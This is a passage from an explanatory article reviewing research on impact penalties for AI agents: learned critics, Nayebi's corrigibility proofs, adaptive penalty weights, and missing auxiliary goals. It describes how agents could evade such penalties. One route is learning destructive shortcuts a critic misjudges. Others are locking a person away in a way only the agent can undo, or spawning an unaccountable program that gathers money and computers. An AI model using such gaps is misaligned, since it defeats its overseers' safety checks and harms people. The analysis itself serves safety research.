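| Exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Learned critic | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The critic prevented most of the side effects, and in the largest world it was the only option. But it was clearly less reliable than exact values, even though the worlds were small and the researchers let its agents lose up to 10% of their reward on the main task. The critic was tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues' much deeper contrastive critics might do better, because they learned more accurate maps of which places lead where, but Wang and colleagues did not test them with an impact penalty.

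A contrastive critic would suit AUP less well than some other kinds, because it doesn't estimate what the agent could achieve if it tried. If it also has an uncontrolled offset that depends on the action, the offset would look like a change in the agent's ability to achieve every goal, even if the action had no effect. A critic on its own would also fail the off-switch test in the same way as AUP without a model, since its value for doing nothing assumes that the agent will act well from the next step onwards.

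Errors in unfamiliar states are a more serious concern. Critics tend to be most accurate for goals the agent often visits, while the penalty matters most for actions that lead somewhere new and can't be undone. Training could make this worse. If the critic wrongly predicts that a destructive shortcut changes nothing, the agent gets the full reward without a penalty and learns to take the shortcut.

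One reply is to limit how much harm a given error can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that can't see the whole state, by penalising changes in expected auxiliary utility, calculated from the agent's beliefs about the state. This penalty is one of five objectives in strict order of priority, with the ordinary task last. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible grows at most in proportion to the errors in its learned objectives and its planning. But the proof requires a limit on the error in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, so Nayebi describes the remaining problem as one of data coverage and generalisation.

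Another reply is to adjust the penalty when it turns out to be too weak. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP has no principled way to choose λ. They update it after every action, by

λ(new) = λ(old) + η × (loss − α),

where η is a step size, the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and α is the rate of harm the designers will accept. If α is 0.05, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. If a critic consistently underestimates the effects of harmful actions, λ keeps rising until it makes up for this. The method needs someone to notice the harm, and it learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

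### Harm that no auxiliary goal registers

Even a perfect critic won't make the impact measure work if the auxiliary goals leave out what matters. If L makes up 90% of the auxiliary goals in the maze and X, Y and Z share the rest, the penalty is only 0.1 for going left and 0.9 for going right. If every auxiliary goal is to stand in a certain place, an agent can break vases without affecting its ability to achieve any of those goals.

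In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues argue that the auxiliary set needn't include the right goal, because preserving the ability to achieve many arbitrary goals often preserves it for the right one too. That worked when the goals were random rewards over whole states. For larger worlds, they suggest using goals related to the task. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate the factory's equipment, and use the values it learned for those jobs as the auxiliary values in a more ambitious job. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. Either approach loses some of the idea's original appeal, since someone must again think about what the agent could damage.

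The recent variants differ in how much the choice of auxiliary goals matters. Nayebi's proofs assume only that the goals are diverse, although he suggests including one that depends on whether the off-switch still works. Diversity is hard to check, because a set of goals can vary in many ways and still include none that involves the vase.

Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary values with arbitrary scores, which can come from smaller language models that review each proposed action. Their guarantee requires every action other than the safe default to change at least one score. Missing goals are a problem because a harmful action that changes none of the scores has zero penalty whatever the value of λ, so raising λ can't stop it. When they varied the number of reviewers from one to ten, the harm rate stayed near its target, and adding reviewers only made it more precise. But the reviewers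 were language models that could already recognize suspicious code, so this result doesn't support using random goals. Overman and Bayati did use auxiliary rewards in a gridworld comparison with ordinary AUP, but they chose one for each of the eight species the agent might harm.

The penalty can also miss harm to other people because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP and the future-task method protect only the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) likewise describes the future-task bonus as based on the agent's own ability to complete tasks. Suppose a robot locks a worker in a storeroom and keeps the key. The worker has lost almost every option, but the robot can unlock the door in one step, so it can still do nearly everything it could before. Turner and colleagues prove that a change the agent can make or undo in one step alters the value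 of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most 1, whereas the maximum for any change is about 250 when γ = 0.996.

Impact measures built on auxiliary goals do detect some harm to people. In the gridworld, bumping into the person removed them permanently, which put many states out of the agent's reach. But these measures can miss harm that the agent could reverse but the victim couldn't, and harm too far away to affect the agent's own values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the second case.

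Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* that a side-effect penalty can also prevent an agent from helping. Their agent moves through a small maze with water vats, which it can smash but not repair, and in some mazes a person is trapped in one of them. The only explicit reward is for reaching a target quickly. In one maze, the occupied vat stood on the shortest route, and agents without a penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes just by taking that route. With a penalty based on values for random rewards, the rate was 0.3%. The agent incurred no penalty for leaving the person in the vat, because the person would also have stayed there if it had done nothing.

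Tong and colleagues address this by using the same random-reward values to assess the other person's situation too. With this extra term, agents freed the person in at least 99.5% of episodes in all four mazes with a person in them, and they still avoided smashing empty vats where they could. The agent could judge the person's situation from its own experience because it also got stuck if it stepped into a vat. A robot would find it much harder to judge situations that harm people but not robots, such as a room without air.

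An agent could also avoid the penalty by giving power to a second agent. Suppose it writes a program that acquires money and computers to complete the task and takes no further orders. The program gains a great deal of power, but the first agent can achieve about as much as before, so its auxiliary values may barely change. If the program did take orders, the first agent would be better able to achieve its auxiliary goals. AUP would partly discourage this because it penalizes gains, but a measure that counts only losses wouldn't.

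Nayebi responds by requiring any agent the first one creates to have the same five objectives, including the impact penalty. This rule applies to a specific action in his framework for creating another agent. It would be harder to enforce if the agent could get the same result by hiring someone or persuading an existing system to help. Nayebi also considers agents whose objectives an attacker has overwritten. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the safety conditions, but that a procedure can efficiently check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.
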